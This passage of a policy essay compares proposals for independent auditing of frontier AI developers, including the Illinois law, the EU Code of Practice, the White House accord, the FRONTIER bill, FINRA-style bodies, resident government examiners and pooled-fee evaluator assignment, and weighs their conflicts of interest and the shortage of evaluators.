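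The company retains the auditor, which in practice means choosing and paying it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the law requires auditors to be independent and experienced and entitles them to all the materials they need. The auditor also can have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state officials.

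The Illinois law's main weakness is the standard its audits use. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If company A promises to test its models for five dangers but tests for four, and company B promises to test for two and does so, A fails the audit and B passes, although A tested for twice as many. Facebook's clean assessments during the Cambridge Analytica affair had the same flaw. The law does list subjects that a company's safety framework must cover, so B could not omit those, but it could make weaker promises.

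The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a similar case, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. New York State's legislature later passed an audit requirement for AI developers resembling the one in Illinois, but according to the NYU centre, legislators dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

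Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The company appoints the evaluator, and the Code creates no outside fund to pay for the work. The Code exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies an incentive not to search thoroughly.

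The EU could also do its own checks. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, draft rules would let the European Commission access a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on, with every level of access that the company gives its own employees. If the Commission used these powers on a random sample of models, its checks would closely resemble Gujarat's back-checks.

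Interface, a think tank, argues that AI should undergo outside assessment, as EU law already requires for syringes and boilers. It also cites the annual audits of very large online platforms as a precedent. Those platforms pay for their own audits, so the precedent supports compulsory review but not funding reviewers independently of the companies they review.

### The White House accord and an industry standards body

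The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and form board committees to read the results. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

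Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. They also aim to hold board committee meetings by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

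Under these terms, the company writes the controls and hires the firm that tests them, much as Facebook did. Reporting to a committee of independent directors is better than reporting to the managers who wrote the controls, but the listed commitments do not require the company to publish the audit or show it to an official. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the government task force behind the accord has no statutory authority. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also sees a loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Nobody has yet given a good answer, though Desai has an interest in the question because her firm sells this kind of assurance.

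In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it but can't choose their examiner, and most have to join to deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. If an AI body copied all of this, no single company could threaten to take its business away from an examiner, so the pressure described by the theory of auditing would be much weaker.

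The members might still be lenient with one another. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, whereas an AI body might have half a dozen important members, few enough to agree informally not to examine one another closely. But these companies are also fierce rivals, so each has a reason to want the others examined strictly, particularly if they have all promised to slow down. How strict they would be probably depends on whether a public authority oversees the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

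A body that tested only finished models would also be too late to catch dangers from models still in internal use, as in the Hugging Face breach.

### The FRONTIER bill

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no progress beyond the bill's referral to two House committees in July. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht.

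Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, which is much more useful to know than whether the company followed them.

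Several of the bill's terms address problems reviewers have had elsewhere. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so managers could not soften the report first. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access. The company could redact the public version only for listed reasons such as trade secrets and security, and a Commerce official could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far. The department could also order another assessment to check the first one's findings, which would work as a back-check if it happened often enough.

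The company would still choose and pay its verifier. Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest, as certification was meant to do in Gujarat, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed firm.

The bill tries to discourage leniency by letting the department revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. The verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the model fell short because the company didn't act. In the earlier model, revocation raises L, the cost of exposure. But a verifier might also try to protect its licence by recommending every fix it can think of, and a company with 200 recommendations may have trouble telling which five matter.

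Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This lowers L, but probably not by much, because most evaluators could never pay the damages from a disaster anyway. Without immunity, few good evaluators might apply for a licence.

The standard that verifiers would apply is more troubling. Under it, a company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected damage from a catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $500 billion, and there is a 1% chance that it causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 4%. The people who would bear the damage may not be the ones who receive the benefits, and evaluators have no established way to estimate the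 expected benefits or the expected damage.

The bill is also less strict about correction than most monitorships. A company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about each recommendation, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation would apply to companies that don't respond or that withhold access. The bill leaves later regulations to decide when a company has to correct a fault.

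Emergencies are an exception. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Evaluators now working in AI companies have no one with that power to report to. A suspension would expire after 45 days unless the secretary made a fuller written finding, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

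Choosing the Commerce Department may be a weakness, because the department also promotes American business. An official responsible for keeping American AI ahead could become lenient, as some state bank supervisors seem to have done out of concern for the local economy.

The bill would also override state rules on AI audits, including the Illinois law, according to the sponsors' summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. A reporting channel would be easy to add. Overriding state rules involves a trade-off, since one strong national standard could be better than several weak state ones, but the national standard might also be weak, and states could not improve on it.

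### Government examiners inside the company

Amodei's banking comparison suggests a further step, in which the people at the desks work for the government. Charnock and colleagues list several American precedents. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and one federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Slaughterhouses can't legally process animals for human food without a federal inspector present. The AI equivalent would be to ban training runs above a certain size unless an inspector was on site, which would give the inspector far more power than any evaluator has now.

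Government examiners would solve the problems of selection and payment, at least for individual companies. They would also have a clear reporting line to people who can punish the company. But the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's experience shows that examiners with secure jobs and legal powers can still be too deferential.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its bank supervision. The staff he interviewed described an organisation in which people were afraid to speak up, tried too hard to reach consensus and deferred to the banks they supervised. One said that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in.

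Beim's interviews took place after an obvious failure, and they can't show that working inside the banks caused the examiners' deference. A cautious hierarchy at the New York Fed could have silenced examiners even if they had worked in its own offices. Still, his findings fit the evidence on auditors who return to the same factory. They also matter for private evaluators, who have the same daily contact with the companies they review but lack the examiners' legal powers.

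Examiners should probably still work inside companies, because they need time to learn how a company works. Suppose a new examiner finds 50% of the serious faults and reports 95% of those. After a year, the examiner finds 80% and reports 90%. After five years, the examiner finds 85% but reports only 65%, having made friends and got used to the company's habits. The share of serious faults reported rises from about 48% to 72%, then falls to 55%. With these invented figures, replacing examiners after two or three years makes sense, as does staggering the replacements so that someone always knows the company well.

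Governments can also limit residents' closeness to the company through rotation or cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues note already apply in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. A visiting team could also repeat some of the residents' work. Pay is harder to fix, because the government would be competing for people who can earn millions of dollars at AI companies.

### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

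The Gujarat reform suggests another option, where all the companies pay into a fund and somebody else assigns the evaluators. Among AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to proposing this. It has said it prefers pooled funding, and it has a separate plan for assigning evaluators.

This proposal has the best experimental support, but the Gujarat trial tested pooled fees only together with back-checks and random assignment of auditors, so a fund by itself might achieve little.

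American nuclear plants and national banks already fund their regulators this way, through compulsory fees. But paying into a shared fund does little to help if companies can still choose who examines them, as companies in banking have sometimes been able to do. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from one federal regulator to another that had a reputation for being more lenient and depended on fees from the companies it supervised.

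A fund would create a new kind of dependence, because an evaluator that relied on it alone could lose all its income. An evaluator with five equal clients loses only a fifth when one leaves. If the companies controlled the fund, they could quietly cut off funding to an evaluator they all disliked. The fund's managers should therefore be independent of the companies, make grants for several years at a time and publish their reasons when they stop funding an evaluator.

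The fund could list the organisations that are qualified for a task and have no conflicts of interest, then choose among them at random. This would avoid giving organisations tasks they lack the expertise for, as a pure lottery would.

The FRONTIER bill could accommodate such a system fairly easily. It already requires the Commerce Department to collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could have the department collect the verifiers' fees in the same way and assign the verifiers, without changing the rest of the bill.

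The proposals differ most in who chooses the reviewer and who sees the findings.

| Proposal | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Open | Open, but no payment tied to findings | Board and public | Access like that of privileged staff; limited redactions |
| GovAI paper | Open | Open, but no payment tied to findings | Senior employee, then board; public every quarter | Access like that of risk-assessment staff; limited redactions |
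| Illinois law | Company | Company | Company, state officials and public | All necessary materials; redacted report |
| White House accord | Company | Open | Board committee | Open |
| FRONTIER bill's verifiers | Company, from licensed firms | Company | Company and Commerce Department together, then public | All necessary information; an official settles disputes over redactions |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The body | Its members | The body | Tests before release; the rest is open |
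| Government examiners | Government | Government, or industry through compulsory fees | Government | Broad access; bank examiners' reports are confidential |
| Pooled fund | Third party | All companies | Open | Open |

### Too few evaluators

All these proposals need people who understand the most advanced AI models and don't work for the companies that build them. Charnock and colleagues say there are few such people. If each company had a team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, for each of the three subjects in the GovAI plan, it would need 18 people, and the accord's six companies would need 108. Adding a second team to check each team's work would raise the total to 216.

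Strict independence rules make the shortage of evaluators worse. The Forum's first condition would probably exclude Accenture as an evaluator at Anthropic, and large consulting firms are among the few organisations that could hire hundreds of evaluators quickly. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical, so they emphasise disclosing and managing conflicts instead. But disclosure alone has worked poorly in experiments, so someone else should at least check the work of an evaluator with a serious conflict.

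Methods are scarce as well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, including third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. More staff would not solve this. The foreclosure review had plenty of consultants and still failed, partly because they had no common definition of an error.

The FRONTIER bill makes some allowance for the shortage of verifiers. Companies would not have to retain one until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for it, and the GAO would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed. Virginia has taken a slower approach. According to DLA Piper, a new state law requires officials to study whether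 a system of independent verifiers is feasible.

Because competent evaluators are scarce, it would be sensible to start with a few subjects and the companies with the most capable models. Funding training and shared test methods would also help more than requiring every developer to find an auditor at once. If demand for clean certificates grows faster than the supply of competent evaluators, less competent ones will issue the certificates.

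### Whether reviews make dangerous companies look safe

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that evaluators can find problems but can't stop a company from building a dangerous model, and that their presence makes the company look responsible. They also say a company should have to show that its model is safe, whereas evaluation lets it carry on unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous. Evaluators need the companies' permission to work, and many of their staff have worked at AI companies or may do so later. Evaluation also takes money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

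The evidence supports parts of this. Facebook's clean assessments gave false reassurance, and honest audits in Gujarat changed little where the regulator rarely punished anyone. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who is more supportive of evaluation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

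Supporters of evaluation reply that a law restraining AI companies would need people who could check whether the companies were obeying it. Illinois will need auditors in 2028, and the organisations now working inside AI companies are learning how to do the job. Evaluators also publish findings that companies would rather play down, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A legislature could shift the burden of proof by requiring a positive finding of safety before a company trains or releases a model, and evaluators would then do much the same work under a stricter rule.

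The disagreement depends largely on whether voluntary reviews make binding laws less likely. Suppose that a good law would prevent 60% of the harm from unsafe AI and voluntary reviews alone would prevent 10%. If there is a 30% chance of getting the law without voluntary reviews, the expected reduction in harm is 18%. With voluntary reviews, it is 60p + 10(1 − p) per cent, where p is the new chance of getting the law. So in this example, voluntary reviews do more harm than good only if they cut the chance of the law from 30% to below 16%.

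The evidence on how embedded evaluators affect legislation is mixed. According to the NYU centre, Anthropic and OpenAI, which host most of them, stayed out of the industry's campaign against the Illinois law. But OpenAI supports the FRONTIER bill, which would replace that law. President Trump has praised the accord as "self-policing", the kind of reassurance the critics fear.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by stating prominently what they could not examine and which recommendations the company has ignored. They could also insist on the right to leave early and publish their reasons. Then a company that advertised their presence but ignored them would lose more than if it had never invited them.
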